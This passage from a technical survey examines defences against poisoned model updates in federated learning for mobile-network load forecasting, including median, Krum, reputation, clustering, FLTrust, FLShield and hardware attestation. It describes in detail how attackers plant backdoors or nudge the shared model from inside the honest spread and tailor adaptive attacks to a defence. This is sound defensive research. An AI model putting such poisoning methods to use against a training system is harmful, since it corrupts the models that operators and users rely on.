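The proof for the median also requires more than four times as many stations as parameters, even without its logarithmic factor. A forecaster with 5,600 parameters would need over 22,000 stations. The median can work with far fewer, as it did in the digit test with 40 machines, but the theorem offers no assurance to an operator with a hundred cells. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) adds that under weaker assumptions about honest updates, the error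 of both the median and the trimmed mean can exceed the best achievable by a factor of √*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters. For that forecaster, the factor is about 75.

Some error would remain under any rule. Suppose four stations send 1.0 and one sends 0.5. If the 0.5 is false, the honest mean is 1.0. If it comes from an honest but unusual cell, and one of the stations sending 1.0 is the attacker, the honest mean is 0.875. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so no formula can be right in both cases. In the general result of Bareilles and colleagues, the worst-case squared error is at least

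$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

times the variance of the honest updates. That is a third of the variance for one attacker in five, and twice the variance for four in ten. For the usual form of MultiKrum, which averages *n* − *f* updates, the worst case is at least four times this minimum when attackers make up less than a third of the group.

### Pulling the model from inside the honest spread

An attacker who knows the median rule has no reason to send −9. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 1.0, and four honest stations send 0.90, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.10. If a fifth station sends 0.95, the median becomes 0.95. Sending −9 would have produced the same median, so the rule has limited the damage as intended. But an honest station also sent 0.95, so nobody has grounds to reject the attacker's value.

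All five stations start the next round from 0.95. Honest training moves the parameter back towards 1.0, and the total harm depends on how quickly it does so. Say the honest stations close a tenth of the remaining gap each round, their spread stays the same, and the attacker lowers the shared value by another 0.05 each time. After ten rounds the shared value is about 0.67, and it eventually settles at 0.5, a shift of 0.5, although the honest values never differed by more than 0.2 in any round. If the honest stations close half the gap each round, the shared value settles at 0.9.

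Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tried an attack of this kind on medical data from small groups of hospitals. The attacker set every parameter one standard deviation below the honest mean. In a group of four hospitals predicting heart disease, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital was essentially unchanged under the plain mean but fell by 9.5 percentage points under the median. The median, used as a defence, made the attack more damaging, probably because one update can change which value is in the middle of four, whereas it counts for only a quarter of the mean.

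Malkani's results matter here because a macro station and the few small cells around it may form a group just as small. With four participants, Krum has no guarantee against even one attacker, and the trimmed mean is the same as the median.

Weighting by data size is dangerous in such groups. In a set of skin images from six centres, one centre held 53.4 percent of the training images, so a median weighted by data size returned that centre's update in every round. When that centre became malicious, its false updates lowered accuracy by 25.1 points, compared with 3.8 points under the unweighted median. An operator has even more reason to leave the weights out, since its stations report their own sample counts and could misreport them.

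Robust rules can also make the model worse when nobody is attacking. On the skin images, the unweighted median scored 44.3 percent, compared with 49.6 percent for the plain mean, because the median gave the largest centre less than half of an equal share of influence. In the heart-disease group, the smallest hospital lost influence instead. Each of these two sites had sent the most unusual updates in its group. Centred clipping, which shortens any update that is too far from a central point, scored within 0.2 points of the plain mean on the skin images.

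### Keeping a record of each station

An honest station that sends one odd update on the night of a concert differs from a station that sends odd updates every night, but a rule that starts afresh each round cannot take this into account. Reputation methods keep a running score for each participant. Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, designed one for 5G networks. Each round has four steps:

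1. The server finds the geometric median of the updates, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
2. It measures each update's distance Δ from that point and converts it to a mark φ. The mark is 1 below a lower threshold, 0 above an upper one, and falls in a straight line between them.
3. It averages the updates, weighting each by its mark multiplied by the station's reputation *r*.
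4. It moves the reputation part of the way towards the new mark:

$$r^{t+1}=\rho\,r^t+(1-\rho)\,\varphi(\Delta)$$

The nearer ρ is to 1, the longer the memory.

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the method on traffic from a private 5G testbed. Ten participants with unequal mixes of data trained a model to classify the traffic as benign or hostile. Under attack, the method reached 98.66 percent accuracy, compared with 47.31 percent for the plain mean, 71.24 percent for the median and 23.73 percent for Krum. Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, reached 96.15 percent. Without the reputations, which give the new method its memory, its accuracy dropped to 84.77 percent.

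These figures call for caution. In the test without reputations, 70 percent of the participants were attackers, and no rule based on comparing updates can be guaranteed to work with that many. If the attackers had all agreed on one false target, they could have moved the geometric median to it, so the success must depend partly on the particular attacks used. Accuracy also depends on the thresholds. Raising them from 3 and 7 to 10 and 20 cut it to 55.35 percent, so the operator needs to know roughly how far apart honest updates normally are. Sheikhi and colleagues call all their improvements statistically significant, but their table gives a p-value of 0.66 for the comparison with Krum, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 75 points.

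Reputations also take time to fall. In a simulation in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a fifth of the participants began flipping their updates in round 10. The server identified them within 15 to 20 rounds. Some later recovered part of their reputation by sending honest updates for a while, but the recovery was small because past behavior continued to count for a long time.

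Flipped updates are easy to spot, but subtler ones are harder to detect. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) simulated an older scheme in which participants' data differed and attackers planted backdoors discreetly. The attackers' reputations stayed as high as about 0.85. A reputation combines judgements made in single rounds, and averaging those judgements does not correct them if they are wrong. For example, the station that sends 0.95 in every round would earn a perfect score.

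### Sorting updates into groups

Another approach is to look for clusters. If attackers share a goal, their updates may form a group apart from the honest ones. Older methods split the updates into two clusters and keep the larger, so they discard honest updates in any round without an attack. The attackers' updates are also not necessarily in the smaller cluster, as *STAR-FL* (2026) points out.

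*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid both errors. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most. It then groups the resulting points by density, which can produce one or more clusters and leave some points ungrouped. A small generator network creates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, and the server groups all the points again. The artificial points can link the cluster to an honest station's update slightly outside it, while an update far away stays out. The server then averages the real updates in the honest cluster.

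The server must already know at least two honest participants to tell which cluster is honest, and it uses the distance between two such participants to set the scale for the grouping. EnCAgg therefore needs participants trusted in advance instead of trusted data. A mobile operator might be able to provide them by naming a few inspected stations on guarded sites. *GShield* (2025), which groups updates by the angle between them, does not need clean outside data.

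Krum and the clustering methods make different assumptions about what an attack looks like. Krum favors updates that are close to others, on the theory that honest ones cluster. *STAR-FL* and EnCAgg start from the observation that poisoned updates tend to be more alike than honest ones, which scatter because the participants' data differ. If that is right, closeness can be a warning sign, though two honest office cells on the same street may also send nearly identical updates.

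### A method built for cellular traffic

*Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Ma, Yang and Jiao, 2025) applies the comparative approach to load forecasting. Its method, BAFDP, differs from ordinary federated learning in three ways.

Training is asynchronous. The server updates the shared model as soon as a set number of stations have reported, so one slow link does not delay the other stations.

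Each station also adds random noise to its training inputs, so that an outsider who studies its parameters learns less about the underlying traffic. The noise does nothing against poisoning and may slightly help an attacker, since poisoned updates are harder to detect when honest ones are noisier.

The defence against poisoning is a penalty on the gap between the shared parameters *z* and each station's parameters ωᵢ, equal to the sum of the absolute differences multiplied by a constant ψ. When the server adjusts *z*, this penalty contributes

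$$\psi\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(z-\omega_i)$$

The sign is +1, −1 or 0, however large the difference is. If the shared value is 1.0, a station at −9 pulls it down as hard as a station at 0.9. The penalty is closely related to the median, which minimises the sum of absolute differences. It therefore has the same weakness, because an attacker just below the honest values pulls with full strength.

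Ma and colleagues used three sets of hourly records. Two, from Milan and Trento, cover November and December 2013 and were supplemented with local tweets and news. The third, from a private 4G operator, covers 16 days around New Year 2021. They tested on the last seven days of each set. With no attackers, BAFDP had the lowest error of nine methods on 11 of 12 measures. For next-hour predictions on the 4G data, its root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 0.529 gigabytes, barely better than the runner-up's 0.533.

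The attack experiments used only the Milan data and compared the method with RSA and DP-RSA, two related methods that also use a penalty. The table gives the RMSE and the mean absolute error (MAE) in the dataset's units of traffic.

| Method | Attackers | Next hour: RMSE | Next hour: MAE | Next day: RMSE | Next day: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFDP | none | 55.7 | 28.1 | 88.0 | 43.6 |
| BAFDP | 10% | 55.5 | 28.0 | 96.0 | 46.0 |
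| BAFDP | 30% | 59.1 | 29.8 | 105.2 | 48.8 |
| RSA | 10% | 56.9 | 29.8 | 97.5 | 51.2 |
| DP-RSA | 10% | 57.6 | 30.7 | 97.5 | 51.7 |

With 30 percent attackers, BAFDP's RMSE rose by 6 percent for next-hour forecasts and 20 percent for next-day forecasts. The model is still usable, and its next-day RMSE is lower than the 113.2 that one of the ordinary federated methods had without any attack. The effect of 10 percent attackers is less clear. The next-hour error fell slightly, which suggests that small differences in this table are due to chance. The next-day RMSE rose to 96.0, but with no attackers it varied between 88.0 and 98.4 depending on the privacy setting.

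Ma and colleagues don't specify how strong the attacks were. They say only that the attackers collude and send arbitrary messages, which could mean values like −9 or values like 0.95. They also give no results for the plain mean, the median or Krum under the same attack, so readers can't tell how much it would have harmed an undefended model. The results show that BAFDP can withstand some attack by almost a third of the participants, but reveal little about how it would perform against a careful one.

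Ma and colleagues considered checking updates against a root dataset, a small clean dataset that the server collects itself, but decided against it because such data are difficult to obtain in a large distributed system. *FedUP* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that the data would have to be representative as well as clean. A company training on strangers' phones does face this difficulty, but an operator that forecasts its own traffic already has load logs from its cells.

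## The case for checking updates and outputs against a trusted reference

Comparing updates shows which stations agree, but not whether they are right. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) trace the weakness of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum to a missing "root of trust". Any participant could be malicious, so the server has no firm basis for calling one update suspicious and another sound. Their remedy is to give the server a reference that can be trusted independently of the participants. The server can then check the direction of each update against its own clean data, or check the resulting model's forecasts against trusted measurements.

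### One round of FLTrust

FLTrust requires the server to have a root dataset. Cao and colleagues use 100 examples by default and mention that Google has employees type on Gboard to create such a set for its next-word predictor. For a forecaster with hourly records, 100 examples would be about four days of one cell's log.

The method works with updates in the strict sense, $g_i=\theta_i^t-\theta^t$. With two parameters, such an update is an arrow on a page, and the same geometry applies with 5,600. An attacker can falsify the arrow's direction, its length or both, so the server handles direction and length separately:

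1. While the stations train on their logs, the server trains a copy of the shared model on the root dataset and obtains its own update, $g_0$.
2. It gives each station a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the station's update and its own. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The server raises negative values to 0:

   $$TS_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

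3. It rescales every station's update to the length of its own:

   $$\bar g_i=\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and moves the shared model by the result, multiplied by a step size α:

   $$g=\frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i TS_i},\qquad \theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\alpha g$$

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0), meaning that training on the root dataset raised the first parameter and left the second alone. Three stations send (0.8, 0.6), (−10, 0) and (3, −4). The cosines are 0.8, −1 and 0.6, so the trust scores are 0.8, 0 and 0.6. The first update already has length 1, and the server shrinks (3, −4), which has length 5, to (0.6, −0.8). The weighted average is

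$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\ 0.6)+0.6\,(0.6,\ -0.8)}{0.8+0.6}=\frac{(1.0,\ 0)}{1.4}\approx(0.71,\ 0)$$

A plain average of the three would have been about (−2.07, −1.13), which would have moved the first parameter the wrong way.

FLTrust removes the second update but only reduces the weight of the third. The third update, (3, −4), points more sideways than forwards, yet it keeps 43 percent of the total weight. Keeping this weight is useful if the update comes from an honest cell with unusual traffic, but it is a problem if the update comes from an attacker.

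An attacker could use such an update to push the model sideways, meaning at right angles to the change that training on the root dataset produces. In a forecaster with 5,600 parameters, there are 5,599 independent sideways directions. An update at an angle φ to the server's direction earns a score of cos φ and, after rescaling, has a sideways part of sin φ. Its sideways pull is therefore roughly proportional to sin φ · cos φ, which is greatest at 45 degrees. Against ten honest stations with scores of 0.8, one attacker at that angle would hold about 8 percent of the weight and push the model sideways by about 6 percent of the server's step each round.

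Rescaling does block two cruder ways to gain influence, sending a huge update and claiming a large number of records. Claiming more records fails because the formula doesn't use sample counts. Rescaling also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues justify by arguing that short updates are more likely to come from honest participants.

### How well FLTrust held up

Cao and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets and one dataset of motion readings from 30 people's phones. By default, a fifth of the participants were malicious. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 100 participants who held different mixes of the classes. Random guessing would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

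| Attack | Plain mean | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 54 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| False labels in the training data | 21 | 56 | 27 | 45 | 18 |
| Designed to defeat Krum | 24 | 90 | 52 | 64 | 18 |
| Designed to defeat the trimmed mean and median | 81 | 51 | 72 | 75 | 20 |
| Designed to defeat FLTrust | 90 | 58 | 69 | 82 | 20 |

Across all six datasets, FLTrust's error under these attacks was at most four points above the plain mean's error with no attack. The other rules did worse, even though Cao and colleagues set up Krum and the trimmed mean with the exact number of attackers, which a real server would not know.

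The attack in the last row is adaptive, meaning that its designers tailored it to the defence. It searches for the false updates that push the shared model furthest from the direction it would otherwise take. The attacker knows everything, including the honest updates and the server's own. The attack starts with updates designed to defeat the trimmed mean, tries small random changes to each, and keeps adjusting them in whatever direction increases the harm. With this attack, Cao and colleagues could raise the hostile share to at least 40 percent on every dataset, and to 60 percent on some, before FLTrust's error rose noticeably above that of the unattacked mean.

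This is strong evidence, but Cao and colleagues designed both the defence and the attack, and they accept that stronger attacks may exist. Their adaptive attack aimed to increase overall error. They also tested a backdoor attack, but did not adapt it to FLTrust in the same way.

Cao and colleagues tested variants of the method on handwritten digits and found that most of its parts were necessary. The full method had an error of 5 or 6 percent. Without the rule that raises negative scores to zero, the error was 28 percent even with no attack. Without rescaling, it reached 94 percent when attackers enlarged their updates. It also reached 94 percent under the adaptive attack when the server included its own update in the average with a full score of 1.

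Training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21 percent, so its hundred examples were too few to train a good model, although they were enough to judge updates from others. One possible objection to the whole approach is that an operator with trusted records from every cell could train on those and would not need updates. A trusted reference is useful when the operator has some trusted data but too little to train a good model without the stations.

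The method also has a theorem showing that, for any number of attackers, the shared model ends up within a fixed distance of the best possible one. The theorem does not require a majority of honest stations, which is the main theoretical advantage over the median or Krum if a bad software release could reach most of a fleet. But the proof assumes that the root dataset and the participants' records come from the same distribution, and that the training problem has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally lack. The guaranteed distance also grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. With 5,600 parameters and 100 examples, that ratio is 56, so the theorem gives little assurance for a forecaster of that size.

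### Testing the forecasts instead of the parameters

The server can also judge a model by its forecasts rather than its parameters. It sets aside trusted measurements that nobody has trained on, runs each submitted model on them, and rejects any model whose forecasts are worse than those of the current shared model.

A refinement called RONI ("reject on negative impact") measures how each submission affects the combined model. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server applies its aggregation rule with and without a participant's model, compares the two results on the validation data, and removes the models that raise the error most.

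In the earlier example with one parameter, suppose the parameter θ is a multiplier, so that the forecast for the next hour is the current load times θ. The trusted records come from a cell with a steady load of one unit. The stations send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −9, which average −1.0 and give a squared error of 4 on those records. Leaving out the −9 changes the mean to 1.0 and reduces the error to zero, while leaving out one of the 1.0s changes the mean to −1.5 and raises the error to 6.25, so the server removes the −9.

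If the fifth station sends 0.5 instead, the mean is 0.9 and the squared error is 0.01. Removing the 0.5 still gives the largest improvement, but real traffic load normally varies from hour to hour, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. An output test measures damage in terms the operator cares about, but it needs enough trusted measurements to detect small effects. Cao and colleagues also note that an earlier method, which used a clean validation set to remove suspicious updates, did not work in many cases.

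The server is the obvious choice to run the test, but designers who think it will have no suitable data give the job to the participants, which again raises the question of whether participants can be trusted. *FedAgain* (2026), a method for identifying kidney stones in medical images, goes furthest in relying on them. Each participant measures the shared model's error on its own validation data and how far its new parameters have moved, then sends both figures to the server, which calculates a trust score from them. This can help with a faulty participant that reports honestly, but a malicious one can report whatever figures earn a high score. The server could at least calculate for itself how far the parameters have moved.

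### FLShield and the use of other participants as judges

In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) have participants check one another. They argue that a dataset the server collects may not represent the participants' data, and that expecting the server to hold data at all conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. But a participant who receives someone else's model may be able to reconstruct some of the data it was trained on, and a malicious participant may lie about the test results.

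FLShield deals with both in five steps:

1. The server blends the updates, so that no participant receives anyone else's alone. One version builds a blend around each update, which makes up 25 percent of it. The other updates supply the rest, with more weight for those that point in a similar direction. A second version sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster.
2. Randomly chosen participants run the blends on their own data. For each class of data, they report how much the loss has fallen since the last shared model. Loss is a measure of error that also takes account of how confident the model was.
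3. The server discards reports that differ markedly from the others and averages the rest.
4. It scores each blend by its worst class and keeps the better half of the blends.
5. It goes back to the original updates behind those blends, shortens any that are too long and averages them.

For a blend *E*, the previous shared model *G* and a validator's data $D_v$, the reported figure for class *c* is

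$$\ell_c(E)=\operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in D_v,\ y=c}\big[L(G,x,y)-L(E,x,y)\big]$$

and the blend's score is the smallest of these figures after the server has averaged them across validators. Using the worst class matters because an attack on one class may hardly affect the overall average. Reporting by class also helps validators with different data to agree. In one test, the average distance between two validators' reports was 0.0126 if they held mostly the same class of images and 0.0128 if they did not.

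Kabir and colleagues made 40 percent of the participants malicious and compared FLShield with FLTrust and other defences. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the label attack, malicious participants label cars as trucks. In the backdoor attack, they train the model to classify any picture containing a certain pattern as a bird. "Perfect removal" means the researchers removed every poisoned update themselves.

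| Defence | Cars recognised under label attack | Success of backdoor | Overall accuracy with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 66.3 | 78.9 |
| FLTrust | 57.2 | 20.2 | 77.5 |
| FLShield, clusters | 81.1 | 1.7 | 79.8 |
| FLShield, one blend per update | 83.6 | 1.7 | 77.9 |
| Perfect removal | 83.6 | 2.8 | 79.1 |

FLShield came close to removing targeted attacks completely, but FLTrust did not. Against an attack meant to ruin the whole model, they performed about equally on the same images, with accuracies of 80.8 percent for FLShield and 80.1 percent for FLTrust. FLTrust also did nearly as well as FLShield against label attacks on handwritten digits, so its weakness depends on the task.

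Lying validators achieved little, even when Kabir and colleagues had them tailor their reports to get past the filter. In the worst case, the server still caught 90 percent of poisoned updates. Without the filter it caught only 10 percent, so the defence depends heavily on step 3. Using loss was also important, since none of the malicious blends got through when validators reported it, but 26 percent did when they reported changes in accuracy instead.

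*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler form of peer review. Participants who are not training in the current round receive the individual updates and rank them by their loss on the reviewers' own data. Each reviewer also estimates how many updates are bad by counting those whose loss exceeds the median by more than a threshold. The server uses the median estimate as the number of updates to remove and chooses which ones by majority vote. When 20 of 100 participants were hostile, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.6 percent with *FedReview* and 10 percent with the plain mean, which reached 87.8 percent without an attack. The default threshold is low enough that, if losses are spread evenly around the median, about a quarter of the updates exceed it even when every participant is honest. On the four datasets tested, this did no appreciable harm when there was no attack.

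Neither scheme fits base stations well. FedReview needs spare participants to act as reviewers, but a small group of stations would normally all train in every round. FLShield's detection was slightly worse with only ten validators, and a macro station may have fewer than ten small cells around it. FLShield was also designed for classification, and Kabir and colleagues expect other tasks to be challenging. Load forecasting has no classes, but an operator could group its test records by hour and type of cell and score each model by its worst group. Nobody appears to have tried this as a defence against poisoning.

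Both schemes also rely on an honest majority of judges. They are more informative than comparing parameters, because an attacker has to win a vote about measured performance. But if one bad software release has corrupted most of the stations, most of the judges will be corrupted too. To avoid this, the server has to run the test on records it has independent reason to trust, or assign the test to stations the operator has inspected.

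### What a direction test catches and what an output test catches

A direction test is good at stopping reversed or enormous updates before they affect any forecast. An output test can stop them too if they measurably increase the error. The two tests differ more in how they treat an honest update from an unusual cell. If the update's direction is far from the server's, FLTrust reduces its weight or removes it, whereas an output test keeps it unless it worsens forecasts on the trusted records.

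Output tests can also look for a particular kind of harm. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, studied attackers who try to make a model both inaccurate and unfair between two groups of people. Their server multiplies a direction score like FLTrust's by a penalty for unfairness,

$$\text{Trust}_i=\text{Dev}_i\cdot e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}_i}$$

where Dev is the clipped cosine, Fair is the gap between the groups in the rate of correct positive predictions, and τ sets the severity of the penalty. The server averages only the updates whose trust exceeds a threshold. On criminal-justice records, with the same mix of data at every participant, one such attack barely reduced FLTrust's accuracy, which went from 64.5 to 63.7 percent. But the gap between the groups rose from 0.103 to 0.196. With GuardFed, the gap under attack was 0.044 and accuracy was 65.5 percent. The equivalent in a mobile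 network would be a forecaster that is right on average but always too low for one kind of cell. GuardFed succeeded because Li and colleagues knew which two groups to compare, and an operator would likewise have to decide in advance which kinds of cell to examine separately.

An output test that measures only average accuracy can miss successful attacks. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) reports experiments on computer-network data in which attackers poisoned 1 percent of the records. Flipping the labels cut accuracy to about 4 percent, a drop that such a test would easily catch. When the attackers altered the inputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, and the attack succeeded about 96 percent of the time.

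Backdoors are hard to detect with either kind of test. A participant planting one can train mostly on ordinary data, so its update points in largely the same direction as an honest one. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, FLTrust kept the success rate of backdoors to 3 percent or less. In Kabir and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, with twice the share of attackers and the trigger pattern split between them, the success rate was 20 percent. Output tests can miss backdoors because clean records don't contain the trigger, so overall accuracy barely changes. In the table above, it was 78.9 percent with an undefended backdoor and 79.1 percent after perfect removal.

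FLShield's validators detect a backdoor by noticing that the model improves less at its normal task. This happens because an attacker who puts more trigger examples into each training batch has less room for ordinary ones. When attackers used only four trigger examples per batch, their blends could pass the test, but the backdoor worked just 3.3 percent of the time even with no defence. This trade-off is encouraging, though an attacker might avoid it by training for longer on more ordinary data.

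The operator could test a forecaster for a backdoor by feeding it invented sequences of loads and watching for absurd forecasts. But six past loads with a hundred possible levels each allow a trillion sequences, so finding the backdoor would take luck or some idea of what the attacker wanted.

Output tests can still work under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. FLTrust and rules that test each station's model need to see those updates, but the server can test the new shared model as a whole and go back to the previous version if the error has risen. Kabir and colleagues object that an attacker could then spoil every round and stop training. For a load forecaster, that is probably better than accepting a corrupted model, since the network keeps running on a slightly outdated one and the operator learns that something is wrong.

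### What could serve as a reference in a mobile network

Most of the evidence so far comes from images and tables of personal data. For load forecasting, an operator might use records from audited stations, traffic counts from the core network, a digital twin, or later measurements of the load as the trusted reference. None of these appears to have been cleanly tested in published work as a defence against poisoned updates from base stations.

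Records from audited stations are the closest equivalent of a root dataset. An operator cannot assume that every station's load log is accurate, since a hacked or faulty station may have written a false one. It would need to choose a few stations on guarded sites, verify their software and check their counters against test traffic of known volume. The work seems modest if a few hundred examples are enough, as they were for Cao and colleagues, whose method worked as long as the root dataset did not differ too much from the participants' data. In the closest thing to a trial on mobile traffic, a version of FLTrust failed against Zhang and colleagues' fake stations. This result is discouraging but inconclusive, because that version apparently compared updates with the current shared model instead of the result of training on a root dataset.

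If audited records are scarce, the server can add artificial ones. GuardFed's server held clean records equal to 1 percent of the training data and generated another 4 percent, using a statistical model that reproduces the spread of each variable and the correlations between them. These artificial records cannot supply a stadium's match-day pattern if no audited cell has that pattern.

Audited stations would also become attractive targets. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone, such as an insider, poisons the root dataset. If the server's own update pointed the wrong way, honest stations would receive scores of zero. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the root dataset into parts with different levels of trust, but leave this for future work.

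Traffic counts in the core network would be harder for a station to falsify, because the core measures users' data as it passes through, for billing among other purposes. The server could add up the traffic of the phones on each cell and train its reference update on the totals. It could also check whether a station carries any traffic at all, which would expose a fake one that sends updates but serves no phones. The server could plausibly be connected to this data. *Autonomous CSI Prediction Framework for O-RAN-Enabled 5G mmWave Vehicular Networks* (2026), which has base stations jointly train a model of radio conditions, suggests placing the server in the core network's data-analytics function. But it combines the updates with FedAvg and does not check them against core data.

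The core's traffic counts would not match the stations' logs exactly. The core is not necessarily notified every time a phone moves between neighbouring cells, so it may attribute some traffic to the wrong cell. Traffic volume also differs from radio load, since a phone with a poor signal uses more of a cell's capacity than a phone with a good signal downloading the same file. The counts would probably be better for detecting large falsehoods than for judging small differences between updates.

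A digital twin is a virtual copy of a network that its operator keeps up to date with measurements. *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (2025) proposes twins as a shared model that AI agents could check their observations against, and warns that a manipulated twin could mislead them and cause cascading failures. This risk is serious if the twin itself learns from the stations. *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies such a design, in which each base station has a local twin and a server combines these through federated learning. The attack uses fake twins to poison the combined one. On traffic from Milan, it raised the forecasting error from 0.281 to the reporting limit of 100 with the plain mean, and to about 72 with the paper's proposed defence. A twin can serve as a trusted reference only if it draws on separate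 information, such as maps, antenna settings and core-network counts, and it is then about as trustworthy as those inputs.

Forecasts can be checked against later measurements, which are rarely available for image classification. An hour after the model forecasts the next hour's load, the network has measured the actual load. The closest published method concerns road traffic. In *Individualized Federated Learning for Traffic Prediction with Error Driven Aggregation* (2024), each device combines its model with those of chosen neighbours and tracks its own forecasting error. If the error rises for a set number of rounds in a row, the device drops either the neighbour with the lowest reputation or the one it added last. It can try that neighbour again after a wait, which gets longer each time.

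An operator could do something similar with load forecasts, but a rising error in the shared model wouldn't show which station caused it. The server would have to keep each round's updates, recombine them with one station left out at a time, and test the resulting models against the loads that followed, as in RONI. The load measurements would also have to come from audited stations or the core network, since a hacked station could report whatever load made its update look good. Because the check has to wait for those measurements, it can't prevent the first bad decision, but it could prevent another.

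Forecasts are also harder to check against measured traffic if they control which cells sleep. Suppose a poisoned forecast is too low and a booster cell switches off. Its measured load is then zero, and some of the phones it would have served may get slower connections or none. The traffic recorded nearby therefore understates demand, which makes the false forecast look more accurate than it was. To keep the reference reliable, the operator would have to leave a few randomly chosen cells on regardless of the forecast and use their measurements for the test.

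## The case for proof of how an update was computed

The median, Krum and FLTrust can each reduce the influence of a stadium cell's unusual update because the server has only the update's values and must infer how the station computed them. The server could instead require each station to prove that it started from the current shared model, trained on its own log and followed the agreed procedure. With that proof, the server would have no reason to give an update less weight for being unusual. In the one-parameter example, it would give full weight to a 0.5 that came with a valid proof and reject a 1.0 that came without one.

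Requiring each station to prove how it computed its update works without an honest majority, because the server checks each station's proof separately. The server also doesn't need clean data of its own. However, every station, including the honest ones, has to do extra work in every round.

### Attesting the training program

Many processors contain a protected area, or trusted execution environment, which runs small programs of its own and holds keys that the device's ordinary software cannot read. Remote attestation uses such a key to tell a distant server what the device is running. The basic version has three steps:

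1. The protected hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The server sends a fresh random number, called a challenge, and the hardware signs the fingerprint and the challenge together.
3. The server checks the signature and the challenge, then looks for the fingerprint on its list of approved versions.

This establishes which program the station loaded. But an attacker can exploit a bug to take over a program while it runs, and the fingerprint from start-up would still be correct. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, designed a system called Sentinel that also records what the training program does:

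1. The organisation running the training adds instructions to the program so that it reports every jump, call and return, and every use of important variables.
2. The server sends each participant the shared model and a challenge.
3. The participant trains in ordinary memory while a recorder in the protected hardware logs the path through the program, *CF*, and the use of the variables, *CV*. The learning rate, the batch size and the loaded data become read-only before training starts.
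4. The hardware signs a fingerprint, *H*, of both logs, the update δ and the challenge *ch*:

   $$\sigma=\operatorname{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(CF,\,CV,\,\delta,\,ch)\big)$$

5. The server verifies the signature, compares the path with the one a correct run would take, and checks that only the proper training steps changed the parameters. If anything is wrong, it leaves the update out of the average.

The signature covers both the update and the challenge, so a participant cannot attach a genuine report to a false update or reuse an old report.

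Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 participants and two image datasets. Their attacks either diverted the program to a malicious training routine or replaced the finished update with a false one. In one test, each participant held only half the classes in CIFAR-10, and the diverted program planted a backdoor. With the plain mean, the backdoor worked on 38.5 percent of the pictures containing its trigger, compared with 59.5 percent with the median and 28.3 percent with FLTrust. With Sentinel, no backdoor worked in any of the eight backdoor tests, and accuracy in this one was 64.5 percent, slightly above the 63.5 percent with the plain mean.

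The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because both attacks break exactly the rules that the recorder enforces. None of the reported tests involved false records already in place when the program loaded its data. The claim that Sentinel was also the most accurate defence against attacks meant to ruin the whole model is not true in every case. With CIFAR-10 divided evenly, the median reached 68.5 percent accuracy under one such attack, while Sentinel reached 67.2 percent.

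Attestation adds modest overhead. On Raspberry Pi 5 boards, it lengthened training by 12.5 to 20 percent for image models and by 8.7 to 9.2 percent for a recurrent network, which is designed for sequences and so was the tested model most similar to a load forecaster. Memory use rose by less than 1 percent, and reports took up 2 to 119 kilobytes. The server checked each report in under 7 milliseconds, so it could check a hundred stations in less than a second.

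Sentinel depends on both the protected hardware and the privileged system software that prevents changes to the read-only variables. An intruder who gains full control of a femtocell through a maintenance port, or a supplier whose corrupted release includes the operating system, might also control that software.

### Repeating a sample of the work

The protected hardware can also redo some of the training. *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang and Muhr, 2021) describes a method for processors whose protected memory was too small for efficient training. The participant trains outside the protected area. At each stage it sends a protected module a commitment, a fingerprint that prevents it from changing its results later. The module then repeats a few of the stage's calculations, chosen at random. If one is wrong, the participant loses a deposit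 and its place in the group.

For the largest layer with detailed timings, the module took 0.36 milliseconds to test the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and 0.66 milliseconds to test the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Preparing the commitments took longer, raising the time outside the module from 74 to 85 milliseconds for the forward pass and from 112 to 173 milliseconds for the backward pass.

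Zhang and Muhr prove that this makes honesty the best policy for a participant who cares only about money. If a stage costs *c* to compute and the module tests *p* calculations, the deposit must be at least

$$\frac{c}{1-e^{-(p-1)}}$$

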